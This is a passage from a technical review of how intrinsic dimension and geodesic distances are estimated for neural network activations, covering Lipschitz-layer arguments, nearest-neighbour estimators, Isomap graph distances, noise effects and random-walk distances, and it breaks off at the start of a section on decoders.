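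The argument starts from a limit on how much a layer can stretch distances. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that any two outputs are at most L times as far apart as their inputs. Weighted sums, convolutions, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention, which combines information from different tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs but not when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Operations whose outputs can jump, such as rounding or selecting the top few of several options, are not Lipschitz.

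A Lipschitz function f can lower the pointwise dimension, for example by mapping a surface to a curve, but it cannot raise it. If f has Lipschitz constant L, every input within r/L of x maps to a point within r of f(x), so the ball of radius r around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r/L around x. On a d-dimensional manifold, the probability in the ball around x is about c(r/L)^d. The constants c and L^(−d) do not affect the exponent of r, so the dimension at f(x) is at most d.

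As the sample grows, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator converge to the pointwise dimension, and Gride is meant to estimate the same quantity. If the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, then these estimates do not track even its relative changes, because they rise in the early layers of nearly every network. Schulte and Rügamer note that the proof that it cannot rise also covers data on several separate manifolds, because it applies to each one. They repeated the image-classifier experiment on single ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, and those estimates rose too.

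The proof applies directly to convolutional networks, where each point is the activation of an entire layer. It does not apply directly to transformers, because researchers usually take the activation at one position, such as the last token, and that activation depends on the previous layer's activations at all earlier positions as well as its own. In Llama, for example, prompts that end in the same token all start with the same last-token activation, a single point of dimension 0. These activations spread out only when attention brings in information from the preceding words.

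The same applies to the vision transformers in the study, for which Schulte and Rügamer used the class token, an extra position that starts out identical for every image. The dimension of the class-token activations cannot exceed that of the full input, but it can rise from one layer to the next without contradicting the theorem.

### What drives the estimates up

To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They applied Gride to the last-token activations at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. Distances to neighbours also grew, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts for near and far neighbours, so the ratio between them moved towards 1, which corresponds to a high dimension.

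They then looked for the cause of this separation. The ambient dimension could not be the cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer. The average cosine similarity between activations, which measures how closely their directions agree, hardly changed across layers (about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia). But the length of the activations grew in a pattern close to that of the neighbour distances.

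Longer activations alone would not raise the estimate, though. If a layer multiplies every activation by 3, all distances triple and their ratios stay the same. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.1. The TwoNN estimate from this pair is 1 / log 1.1, or about 10.5, and it is the same when the distances are 3 and 3.3.

The estimate can rise if the layer instead keeps the old differences and adds new ones at right angles to them. If the new differences add 9 to every squared distance, the squared distances become 10 and 10.21. The ratio of the distances falls from 1.1 to 1.0104, and the estimate rises to 96. Real differences would not add exactly the same amount for every pair, but this idealised example shows how sensitive the estimate is to an amount added to every squared distance. It also shows that the estimate rises only if the activations spread out unevenly,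 with new directions gaining weight.

Schulte and Rügamer measured this spread with the von Neumann entropy. They centred the activations, calculated the share p of the total variance along each principal component, and computed

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy of the variance across principal components is 0 if one component has all the variance, and log n if n components share it equally. In the language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers tested, this entropy rose and fell much as the estimated dimension did. One proposed explanation is that the familiar rise and fall in estimated dimension reflects how widely variance is spread over straight directions, rather than the dimension of a manifold.

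However, only the shapes of the two curves match, and the quantities are not interchangeable. Entropy depends only on the variances along the principal components, so the Gaussian cloud that Ansuini and colleagues matched to their VGG-16 activations had the same entropy as the activations. TwoNN gave the cloud a far higher dimension, so the nearest-neighbour estimate must contain information that the entropy lacks. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) also cites a study of models in training by Lee et al. (2025), in which nonlinear intrinsic dimension tracked how meanings combine, while linear dimension tracked more superficial properties of the text.

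### Dimension at a finite scale

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have another argument, which does not need Lipschitz layers. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the set of finite-length prompts is countable. Each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and position, so the set of possible activations is countable too. Any activation that occurs therefore has some probability c greater than 0, and a ball of radius r around it has at least that probability, however small r is. As r shrinks, log c / log r goes to 0, so the true dimension is 0 at every layer.

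Any finite set of points has dimension 0. Schreiber (1999) made this point about measurements of chaotic systems, where researchers extrapolate from the distances they can observe to the infinitely small ones at which mathematicians define dimension. Binnie and colleagues note that a curve can always be drawn through every point of a dataset, so intrinsic dimension is a property of the underlying distribution, not of the dataset.

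Schulte and Rügamer exempt images from the argument because light varies continuously and pixels only round its values, whereas nothing lies between two tokens. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, so the gaps between possible activations may well be far smaller than the distances between 10,000 sampled ones. The estimators use only the distances between samples, and at those distances the activations can behave like a ten-dimensional cloud, whatever their dimension in the limit of small distances.

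The same reasoning offers a reply to the argument about Lipschitz layers, because such a layer can raise the estimated dimension without raising the true one. Suppose 100 points are scattered over a flat strip 1 long and 0.001 wide. The typical spacing along the strip is 0.01, ten times its width, so each point's nearest neighbours lie along its length and TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the short side by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes a square, the points are about 0.1 apart in both directions, and the estimate rises to about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension is 2 before and after the stretch. With 100,000 points on the original strip, the spacing would be 0.0001, a tenth of the width, and the estimate would already be close to 2 before the stretch.

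On this view, a rise in estimated dimension in the early layers means that the network has widened directions that were too thin to register at the given sample size. Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment fits this well, since a large variation in one direction lowered the measured dimension of the input. Under this interpretation, Schulte and Rügamer are right in their main point that the profile does not show the true dimension, but it can still show which differences between inputs are large enough to matter at the scale of the sample.

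One drawback of this weaker reading is that anyone who reports a dimension must also report the sample size and the number of neighbours. Another is that the stretching may have no effect on what the network computes. A network could widen the strip in one layer and narrow it again through the weights of the next without changing its outputs. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* raises this concern about counts of principal components, and the concern applies equally to nearest-neighbour estimates at a finite scale.

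Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show most clearly how the scale of measurement matters in language models. They built datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of distinct nouns from 1 to 10,000. They applied Gride to the final-token activations, comparing the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th.

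Activations for the same word usually lie close together. If each noun occurs m times and k is smaller than m, all k neighbours can be the same noun in different contexts, and the estimate describes how context changes that noun. If k/2 is at least m, both of the neighbours that Gride uses normally belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged. The shift between the two should begin at k = m, which for k = 128 means about 78 different nouns. It began there at every scale tested and in all eight models, and the maximum-likelihood estimator gave the same pattern.

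Differences in how often words are repeated in a sample can reverse a conclusion about language. In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. Each preposition occurred about 230 times on average and each noun about four times, so a preposition's 128 neighbours could all be the same word, while a noun's had to include many different nouns. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

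The peak in the middle layers appeared both among activations of a single word and across different words, which is good evidence that it does not depend on one choice of scale. However, datasets near the transition had a second, sharper peak in the last layers, where activations of the same word cluster less tightly. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to neighbours switching from activations of the same word to those of other words. The late peaks that earlier work found in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models need checking for the same effect.

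### Calibration and generative models

The estimator DANCo (dimensionality from angle and norm concentration) reduces the downward bias by reproducing it in simulated data. For each candidate dimension, it simulates a ball with as many points as the real sample. It then selects the dimension whose simulated points best match the real ones in their distance ratios and in the angles between the lines from a point to its neighbours. Much of the bias cancels out because the simulated points are just as sparse as the real ones. The angles depend on dimension because random directions become more nearly perpendicular as the dimension grows.

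Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested DANCo on 24 synthetic manifolds. Its average error was 6.3%, compared with 11.1% for TwoNN and 18.8% for the maximum-likelihood estimator. They also built a version that uses Gride's ratio of the tenth to the fifth neighbour distance. It was somewhat worse on clean data, but when the noise was 40% of the typical neighbour spacing, its error was 17.6%, compared with 27.7% for DANCo.

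The angles DANCo uses to estimate dimension can also be too small. In a small neighbourhood inside a manifold, the angle at a point between two of its neighbours averages 90 degrees. In a sparse high-dimensional sample, all points are about equally far apart, so a point and two of its neighbours form a nearly equilateral triangle, with angles of about 60 degrees. The angles shrink further if some points lie much farther from the centre than others, as happens with images that differ in contrast. To isolate this effect, Huang and colleagues generated a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud and multiplied each point by a random factor. DANCo estimated its dimension as 22.8, while a "profiled" version, which matches the spread of the angles but ignores their average, estimated 66.7. When they divided out the random factors, the original DANCo estimated 71.9.

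They then applied the Gride versions to four convolutional classifiers, using 500 images at a time. Typical angles ranged from about 45 to 63 degrees across layers, well below the 90 expected in a local neighbourhood. The profiled estimate peaked at values between 115 and 248. At the same layers, the version that also matched the average angle gave 17 to 37. Both estimates came from the same activations, and the true dimension is unknown, so calibration has not established which absolute values are correct.

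The profiled estimates also rose and fell with depth, much like TwoNN's. Schulte and Rügamer suggest, as a minimal test for any new estimator, that its values should not rise across Lipschitz layers. The profiled estimator fails this test. Calibrating against a uniform ball corrects for having too few points, but not for directions in which the data vary too little to detect.

Raw images show the same limitation. For ImageNet pictures of koalas, the profiled version of DANCo estimated a dimension of 45. Huang and colleagues then subtracted each picture's average brightness and divided by its contrast. This can only remove degrees of freedom, yet the estimate rose to 70. As with the strip, reducing the largest variations gave smaller ones more influence on the estimate.

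Other researchers use a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images, instead of comparing neighbouring points. Near the data manifold, the model's corrections point towards the manifold at right angles to it. Subtracting the number of independent directions among these corrections from the ambient dimension gives an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. Huang and colleagues report that Stanczuk et al. obtained 66 to 152 for individual MNIST digits with this method, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 13.3 to 14.1 for the whole dataset. The diffusion method does not depend on the spacing between sampled points, but it does depend on how well the model has learned the data and on the amount of noise added, which sets the scale of the measurement. Such a large gap on one of the simplest image collections is a good reason not to treat any single estimate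 as the number of degrees of freedom.

### One manifold or several

A single estimate for a whole point cloud makes sense only if the cloud has the same dimension throughout. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. One can gradually turn one handwritten 2 into another through shapes that are all 2s, but turning a 2 into an 8 produces some shapes that are neither. An 8 can also probably vary in more ways than a 1.

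Brown and colleagues tested for gaps between image classes using generative models that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. The noise comes from a connected region, which a continuous function cannot break into separate pieces, so a single model must also generate some images between the classes. Using a separate model for each class avoids this. They gave both approaches the same amount of computation and compared their FID scores, which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

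| Dataset | One model | One model per class | Same number of models, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The first three datasets support the hypothesis, and the random groups show that the advantage of separate models did not come from having more models. On SVHN, random groups did better than real classes. On CIFAR-100, separate models did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. Narrow bridges of rare images between the classes would probably give separate models a similar advantage, so the experiment is stronger evidence for dense clusters than for true gaps.

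They also applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class separately, and the estimated dimension varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. These estimates depend on scale like any others, so part of the variation could come from how far each class extends in its thinner directions. An average over all classes may still not describe any of them well.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether language models' token embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model uses any context. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth manifold, the slope of this plot is the dimension and should stay constant until r is large enough for the manifold's curvature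 to matter. A statistically significant change of slope at a smaller radius is evidence that the embeddings don't lie on a smooth manifold.

They also tested a looser model, called a fibre bundle, in which the data may have extra short directions. The narrow strip, for example, has a slope of 2 at radii below its width and 1 at radii above it. Under this model, the slope may fall as the radius r grows but may not rise.

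Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma 7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254, or between 0.10% and 0.14% of each vocabulary. A single irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold, but these counts do not show that most of the space is irregular. Failing to reject the hypothesis at the other tokens does not confirm it there either. The looser model had fewer rejections, with 12 at smaller radii and 7 at larger radii for GPT-2, 1 and 2 for Mistral, 1 in total for Llemma and none for Pythia.

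Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test is valid only for radii below the manifold's reach, the distance within which every point in space has a unique nearest point on the manifold. They estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. The reach is small where a manifold bends sharply, so if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the rejections may indicate strong curvature rather than a break in the manifold.

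The estimated dimension also varied greatly between tokens. In Mistral at smaller radii, the estimate was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter. At larger radii, the middle half of the estimates lay between 5 and 9. In Llemma at smaller radii, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile were all 4,096, the full ambient dimension. A vocabulary of 32,016 points is far too small to support an estimate that high, so the figure probably reflects an abrupt jump in the number of neighbours at the distance where a token's first neighbours appear.

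These embeddings are only the input to the first layer, but Robinson and colleagues prove that, for almost any transformer, irregularities among them carry through to the output if one collects enough output tokens relative to the dimension of the embedding space. Whether the theorem applies can depend on the scale at which one estimates a model's dimension. Mistral and Pythia meet its conditions with both the small-radius and large-radius estimates, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with the large-radius estimates.

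## Distances along a neighbourhood graph

An estimate of dimension describes the data around one activation at a time. Measuring how far apart two distant activations are along the manifold requires a path between them, but the manifold is unknown. The usual workaround is to build the path from straight segments between neighbouring sampled activations. If the segments are short, they stay close to the manifold, and their lengths add up to roughly the geodesic distance. This works well on clean samples of curves and surfaces, but with noise in thousands of dimensions it can make completely flat data look strongly curved.

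### The Isomap procedure

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced the best-known version, Isomap, in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. The steps are:

1. Choose neighbours. Join two points with an edge if they are closer than some radius ε, or if one is among the K nearest neighbours of the other.
2. Give each edge a length equal to the straight-line distance between its ends.
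3. For every pair of points, find the path along edges with the smallest total length. This total is the graph distance.
4. Place the points in a space of few dimensions so that straight-line distances there match the graph distances as well as possible.

Dijkstra's algorithm is a standard way to carry out step 3. It sets the distance to the starting point to 0 and the distance to every other point to infinity. It then repeatedly takes the unfinished point with the smallest distance, marks it as finished, and lowers the distance to any neighbour that can be reached by a shorter route through it. For example, suppose A has an edge of length 1.0 to B and one of length 2.5 to C, and B has an edge of length 1.2 to C. Starting from A, the first round sets B's distance to 1.0 and C's to 2.5. The second round finishes B and lowers C's distance to 2.2, the length of the route through B.

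Anyone who wants only the distances can stop after step 3. Step 4 adds errors whenever the manifold has intrinsic curvature, for the same reason that flat maps of the Earth distort distances.

Graph distances can also change which points count as close. Capel points out in the lecture *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction (a.k.a. Manifold Learning)* that a point A may be nearer to C than to B in a straight line but farther from C than from B along the manifold. Rescaling the straight-line distances cannot reproduce this change in order.

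*HOLE* (2025), a tool for interpreting networks, and a study of personas in language models, discussed in a later section, both build such a graph from activations. With real data, the graph may split into pieces with no path between them. Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest deleting the few points that are disconnected from the rest, while *HOLE* uses the straight-line distance between pieces. That fallback could hide the geometry one hopes to measure. In the weekday data, for example, each day has 20 points, so with K = 10 all of a point's neighbours may belong to the same day. The graph would then split into seven pieces, and every distance between days would be a straight-line distance.

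### When graph distance converges to geodesic distance

The guarantee for Isomap goes back to a proof by Bernstein and colleagues from 2000. In *Rehabilitating Isomap*, Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020) restate it for a graph that joins all pairs of points no farther apart than ε. They use three quantities:

- The minimum radius of curvature, r₀, is the radius of the tightest bend that any geodesic makes in the ambient space.
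- The minimum branch separation, s₀, is the largest number such that two points closer than s₀ in a straight line are never more than πr₀ apart along the manifold. On a scroll it is at most the gap between turns.
- The sampling gap, δ, is a distance within which every point of the manifold has a sampled point, measured along the manifold.

For any tolerance λ between 0 and 1, every graph distance is within a fraction λ of the geodesic distance if

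ε < s₀,  ε < (2/π) · r₀ · √(24λ),  and δ < λε/4

Keeping ε below s₀ prevents hops from one turn of a scroll to the next. Keeping ε small relative to r₀ limits how much shorter each hop is than the piece of curve it replaces. A piece of curve of length ℓ has a chord of at least 2r₀ sin(ℓ/2r₀), so when r₀ is 1, a hop that replaces a piece of length 0.5 is at most about 1% too short. A small δ ensures that a chain of sampled points runs close to the true geodesic.

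On a semicircle of radius 1, a tolerance of 10% allows ε = 0.98 and then requires δ below 0.0245, which about 65 evenly spaced points achieve. On a ten-dimensional manifold with the same r₀ and a volume of 1, the same δ requires more than 10 trillion points. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are often stricter than needed. For example, if 21 evenly spaced points on the semicircle have edges only to their immediate neighbours, the graph distance between the ends is 3.138, compared with a true length of 3.142. Still, Tenenbaum and colleagues warned in the original paper that the sample might have to be impractically large when the manifold bends sharply or the density is uneven.

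Trosset and Büyükbaş show that the manifold does not have to be convex for Isomap's graph distances to converge to geodesic distances, although many descriptions of Isomap say it must be. A sheet with a hole in it is not convex, for example, but both the geodesics and the graph paths go around the hole.

For activations, the most important condition is that the points lie exactly on the manifold. *Learning 1-Dimensional Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs* (2020) relaxes this condition for curves, proving convergence when the noise shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But adding prompts does not reduce the scatter of activations, because each new prompt brings its own unrelated variation.

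### Shortcuts

An edge across the gap between two turns of a scroll replaces a long path with a short one. This happens even without noise if the neighbourhood radius ε is larger than the gap, and noise narrows the gap. If noise can move points by up to σ, the manifold thickens into a tube of radius σ, and *Learning Submanifolds for Subsequent Inference on Random Dot Product Graphs, Part 1* (2026) gives the branch separation of this tube as s₀ − 2σ, where s₀ is the separation without noise. For example, if the turns are 1 centimetre apart and noise moves points by up to 0.3 centimetres, the separation falls to 0.4 centimetres.

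In *Spectral Connectivity Analysis*, Lee and Wasserman (2008) tested how much shortcuts distort graph distances. They took two points one turn apart on a flat spiral, 3.46 apart along the curve and 0.60 apart in a straight line. They then generated 1,000 samples of 800 points each, adding noise with a mean of 0.09 to both coordinates, and joined points closer than 0.15. The graph distances between the two points fell into two groups. They were about 15% shorter than without noise when the path followed the spiral, and about 75% shorter when it crossed the gap between turns. The positions of a few stray points determined which group a sample fell into.

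More data made this worse. With a neighbourhood radius of 0.1, the graph distance was usually close to 3.46 for 600 points, ranged between 0.60 and 3.46 for 2,000, and moved towards 0.60 as the sample grew to 4,000 and beyond. The noise was unbounded, so a large enough sample always contained points in the gap, and a single chain of them was enough to create a path across. Lee and Wasserman conclude that graph distance is inconsistent unless the data lie exactly on a manifold. Their result holds for a fixed amount of noise, which is the realistic case for activations.

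One remedy is to find and delete the bad edges. In *Efficient Representations of Signals in Nonlinear Signal Processing*, Brevdo (2011) does this with random walks that occasionally restart, and reports better geodesic estimates on a noisy Swiss roll than earlier rules for removing edges gave.

### Edges without lengths

Some programs skip step 2 and count edges instead of adding their lengths. This can distort distances in a graph of K nearest neighbours, because its edges vary in length. They are longer where points are sparse, since a point's nearest neighbours are farther away there.

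Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, work out what the number of hops converges to. In d dimensions, the distance to the K-th neighbour is proportional to p^(−1/d), where p is the local density of points. The number of hops per unit of length is therefore proportional to p^(1/d). After rescaling, the hop count between two points converges to the smallest possible value of

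∫ p^(1/d) ds

over all paths between them, where ds is a small step along the path. Dense regions are expensive to cross. On a surface, a region with 16 times the density takes four times as many hops per unit of length, so a path that avoids it can be almost four times as long and still win. The shortest paths thus run through the regions where the network rarely produces activations. In an example from the paper, this distorts an Isomap reconstruction badly.

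Using straight-line distances as edge lengths removes this bias. Alamgir and von Luxburg also give edge weights that produce a chosen dependence on density. These weights need no separate density estimate, because the length of an edge already reflects the density around it.

### Inflation in high dimensions

Lee and Wasserman's spiral lies in a plane, where noise soon puts points into the gap. In a space with thousands of dimensions, points displaced in random directions almost never meet in the gap. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) describes this difference for a noisy circle. Noise puts some points inside the circle in two dimensions but none in 50, where it makes all distances similar instead. Graph distances then tend to be too long rather than too short.

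The cause is a sum that Li, Kluger and Landa (2025) write out in *Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise*. If r_i is the squared length of the noise added to point i, then

observed squared distance = true squared distance + r_i + r_j + a fluctuation that averages zero

The noise terms are the same size for near and far pairs, so they change short distances much more than long ones.

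For example, suppose points lie 0.1 apart on a straight segment of length 2 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 displaces every coordinate. The squared length of the noise at each point, r, is then about 4,096 × 0.01² = 0.41, so every squared distance grows by about 0.82. Each hop grows from 0.1 to √(0.01 + 0.82) = 0.91, and 20 hops add up to 18.2. The straight-line distance between the two ends grows only from 2 to 2.2. The ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance is therefore 8.3, although the true ratio is 1.

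This calculation assumes that the graph contains no hops longer than the ones used here. If it does, the shortest path uses them, because a path with fewer hops accumulates less noise.

| Longest hop in the graph | Hops needed | Measured path | Ratio to the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 18.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

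Depending on the neighbourhood size, the same straight segment can therefore give any ratio from 1 to 8. With a fixed K, more data again worsens the problem, because a denser sample has closer neighbours and so the paths consist of shorter hops. This continues until the fluctuations determine which points count as neighbours. Here the fluctuations in each squared distance are about 0.013, already more than the 0.01 that a hop of 0.1 contributes.

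The number of noisy directions matters as well as the amount of noise. If the same total noise lay in two or three directions, a path could run through successive points with similar displacements and avoid most of the length that noise adds. With thousands of directions, no two points in a realistic sample have similar displacements.

Noise of 0.01 per coordinate is also small compared with the distances of interest. In the web text that Gupta and colleagues examined, the scatter for one weekday was about 70% of the distance between neighbouring days, even when measured only in the plane of the ring.

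### Averaging over many paths

A shortest path depends on a handful of edges, and one bad edge can ruin it. Diffusion distance uses all the edges. A random walker starts at point i and at each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. After t steps, it is at point u with some probability p_i(u). The diffusion distance between i and j compares the probabilities for walkers from the two starting points:

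D(i, j)² = the sum over all points u of (p_i(u) − p_j(u))² / s(u)

where s(u) is the share of its time that a very long walk spends at u. If many short routes join i and j, the walkers soon spread over the same points and the distance is small. A stray edge has little effect because few walkers take it. On the noisy spiral, Lee and Wasserman found that the diffusion distances formed a single group with about half the variance of the graph distances.

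Effective resistance treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two points. Suppose 100 separate chains of ten edges join two dense clusters, and treat each cluster as one terminal. The resistance is 10 / 100 = 0.1 ohms. Adding a single shortcut edge lowers the resistance by only 9%, to 0.091 ohms, but cuts the graph distance from 10 edges to 1. In large graphs, however, uncorrected effective resistance depends almost entirely on how many neighbours each of the two points has. Damrich and colleagues therefore use von Luxburg's correction, which subtracts the contribution of these neighbour counts. They prove that the corrected resistance is a sum of squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest walks, so the user doesn't have to choose a walk length t.

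They tested 13 distances, including the ordinary straight-line distance, on whether they revealed known loops. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records the range of radii over which a loop stays open. Each distance scored close to 1 if the true loop stayed open over a much wider range than any other. On 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distance fell to zero once the noise reached about 0.2 per coordinate. Graph distance improved on this only modestly, but diffusion distance and effective resistance still detected the loop clearly. On a sphere, which has no such loop, none of the distances detected one.

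On a torus, the surface of a doughnut, effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did worse, until the team sampled the surface more densely. The team also tested six single-cell datasets of gene activity, where biologists know how many cycles to expect. The two random-walk distances scored higher than the competing methods across all six. For malaria parasites, which have one cycle inside red blood cells and another between human and mosquito, both distances found the two loops with scores above 0.9. No one has yet proved that random-walk distances overcome high-dimensional noise, so the evidence that they do comes from these experiments.

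Distances computed from an unweighted nearest-neighbour graph stay the same if all the activations are multiplied by 10, because the nearest neighbours do not change. A researcher can use these distances to ask whether the activations for the days of the week form a loop. Because they are not lengths, they cannot replace geodesic distance in a comparison with straight-line distance.

### Penalising long hops

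Density-weighted distances still use the shortest path but penalise long hops. Groisman, Jonckheere and Sapienza (2018), in *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean First-Passage Percolation and Distance Learning*, raise the length of each hop to a power α greater than 1 before adding. With α = 2, a single hop of length 1 adds 1 to the total, while ten hops of length 0.1 add only 0.1. The shortest path therefore tends to avoid jumps across empty gaps.

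They prove that, after rescaling by the sample size, this cost converges to a constant times the smallest value of

∫ f^(−(α−1)/d) ds

where f is the density of the data. The sign of the exponent is the reverse of the one for hop counts, so these paths prefer dense regions. Groisman and colleagues call the result the Fermat distance, after the principle that light takes the quickest route through a material. They also show that K need only grow like the logarithm of the sample size. Beyond that, extra neighbours almost never change the shortest path, which largely removes the choice of neighbourhood size. In their earlier work, the distance improved the grouping of data into clusters.

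The proofs assume that points lie exactly on a manifold. In the benchmark of Damrich and colleagues, the Fermat distance made no difference on the noisy circle in 50 dimensions, and the straight segment in 4,096 dimensions suggests why. With α = 2, its 20 short hops add up to 20 × 0.83 = 16.6, while a direct hop from end to end contributes only 4.8. The noise adds 0.82 to each hop, however short, so the penalty no longer favours small steps. Density-weighted paths are also shorter where activations are common. This may suit a study of typical behaviour, but it means that their length, unlike a geodesic's, depends on density as well as shape.

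### Subtracting the noise

Li and colleagues instead try to estimate each r and remove it. Naive estimates fail because a point with little noise looks close to every other point, so it becomes a false neighbour of many of them. Their method assigns each point a different partner, choosing the assignment that minimises the total squared distance between partners. Because every point has one partner and is the partner of one point, the noise terms add the same amount to the total for every possible assignment and don't affect which is chosen. In a large sample of a low-dimensional shape, the partners are truly close, and the observed squared distance between them is approximately r_i + r_j. Several rounds of pairing give enough equations to solve for every r.

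One test used 1,000 points on a circle in 10,000 dimensions, with noise whose strength varied from point to point. t-SNE, a standard plotting method, produced several disconnected blobs from the raw distances but a circle from the corrected ones. On single-cell data, the estimated noise agreed with a standard statistical model of the measurement, and more of each cell's neighbours were of its own type after the correction than before.

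On the straight segment, subtracting 0.82 from each squared distance recovers the true lengths on average but does not remove the fluctuations. For a hop of 0.1, the corrected squared distance is 0.01 ± 0.013, which is too noisy to use, and a shortest path would tend to run through the edges that happen to come out too short. For a hop of 0.5, it is 0.25 ± 0.02, an error of about 4% in the length. The correction therefore works best with hops well above the noise level, though they must still be short compared with the manifold's bends.

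The method treats variation as noise if it is independent from point to point and spread across many directions. With activations, the correction may also subtract real structure if a prompt's topic, length and style all move the activation in ways that a few thousand samples cannot cover.

### Checks on a measured distance

The simplest check is to repeat the measurement with different numbers of neighbours. *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations* (2026) does this for embeddings from four models, where each embedding is a vector that represents a whole text. The table gives the average ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance.

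| Model | K = 10 | K = 15 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 2.36 | 2.12 | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| MPNet | 2.41 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.84 |
| MiniLM | 2.39 | 2.16 | 2.02 | 1.85 |
| Qwen | 2.35 | 2.12 | 1.99 | 1.82 |

At any given K, the ratio differs by no more than about 3% across the four models, while tripling K lowers it by about 23% in each model. The ratio thus depends far more on the graph than on the model. The paper notes that the pattern across groups of texts stays the same as K changes, with lower ratios within a group than between distant groups. Such comparisons within one graph are more reliable than the absolute values.

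A second check is to repeat the measurement on random subsamples. On a clean, well-sampled manifold, the distance between two fixed points should hardly change when half of the other points are removed. If ε is fixed and the distance falls as points are added, shortcuts are the likely cause, as on the spiral. If K is fixed and the distance rises as points are added, inflation is more likely.

Neither check would catch a stable error, but running the whole pipeline on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance (variances and correlations) as the activations can. Ansuini and colleagues used a cloud with matched covariance to test their dimension estimates. The cloud should have the same number of points as the activations, and the graph should have the same settings. A Gaussian cloud has no curvature, so its true ratio is 1, and anything above 1 is an error of the method. Repeating the test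 with several random draws shows how much the error varies.

The error can be large even without separate noise. In a flat cloud of high dimension, neighbours are almost as far apart as any other pair. If neighbours are 0.8 times as far apart as a typical pair, and a typical pair is three hops apart, the ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance is 2.4. The ratios in the table above are all about that size or smaller, so on their own they are not evidence of a curved manifold.

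The flat control is an imperfect match for the activations. A Gaussian cloud spreads into every direction that has variance, while the activations may lie on something thinner, with closer neighbours and different errors in their graph distances. If the activations' ratio is no higher than the control's, the method has therefore not detected curvature, but the data may still be curved. A higher ratio shows that the activations are not just a Gaussian cloud, but clusters can also raise the ratio without any curvature. For example, if three separate clusters sit at the corners of a triangle and the graph has no edges along one side, every path between the two clusters on that side has to go through the third.

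## Distances from a trained decoder and its uncertainty

Every path in a neighbourhood graph runs through individual activations, so their noise adds to its length. Another approach fits a smooth surface to all the activations and measures distances along it. The surface comes from a decoder, a trained function that turns a few latent coordinates into a full activation. Fitting averages out much of the noise, but the surface extends across regions without data, and shortest paths tend to run through those regions. Much of the research on this method therefore concerns how to measure a decoder's uncertainty and how to make paths through uncertain regions count as longer.

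### Arbitrary latent coordinates

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses each data point into d latent coordinates, and a decoder, which reconstructs the point from them. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error. In a variational autoencoder, or VAE, the encoder instead outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the decoder receives a point z sampled from that distribution. The decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every coordinate of the data. Training rewards the model for giving the original data point a high probability and penalises latent Gaussians that differ from a standard Gaussian.

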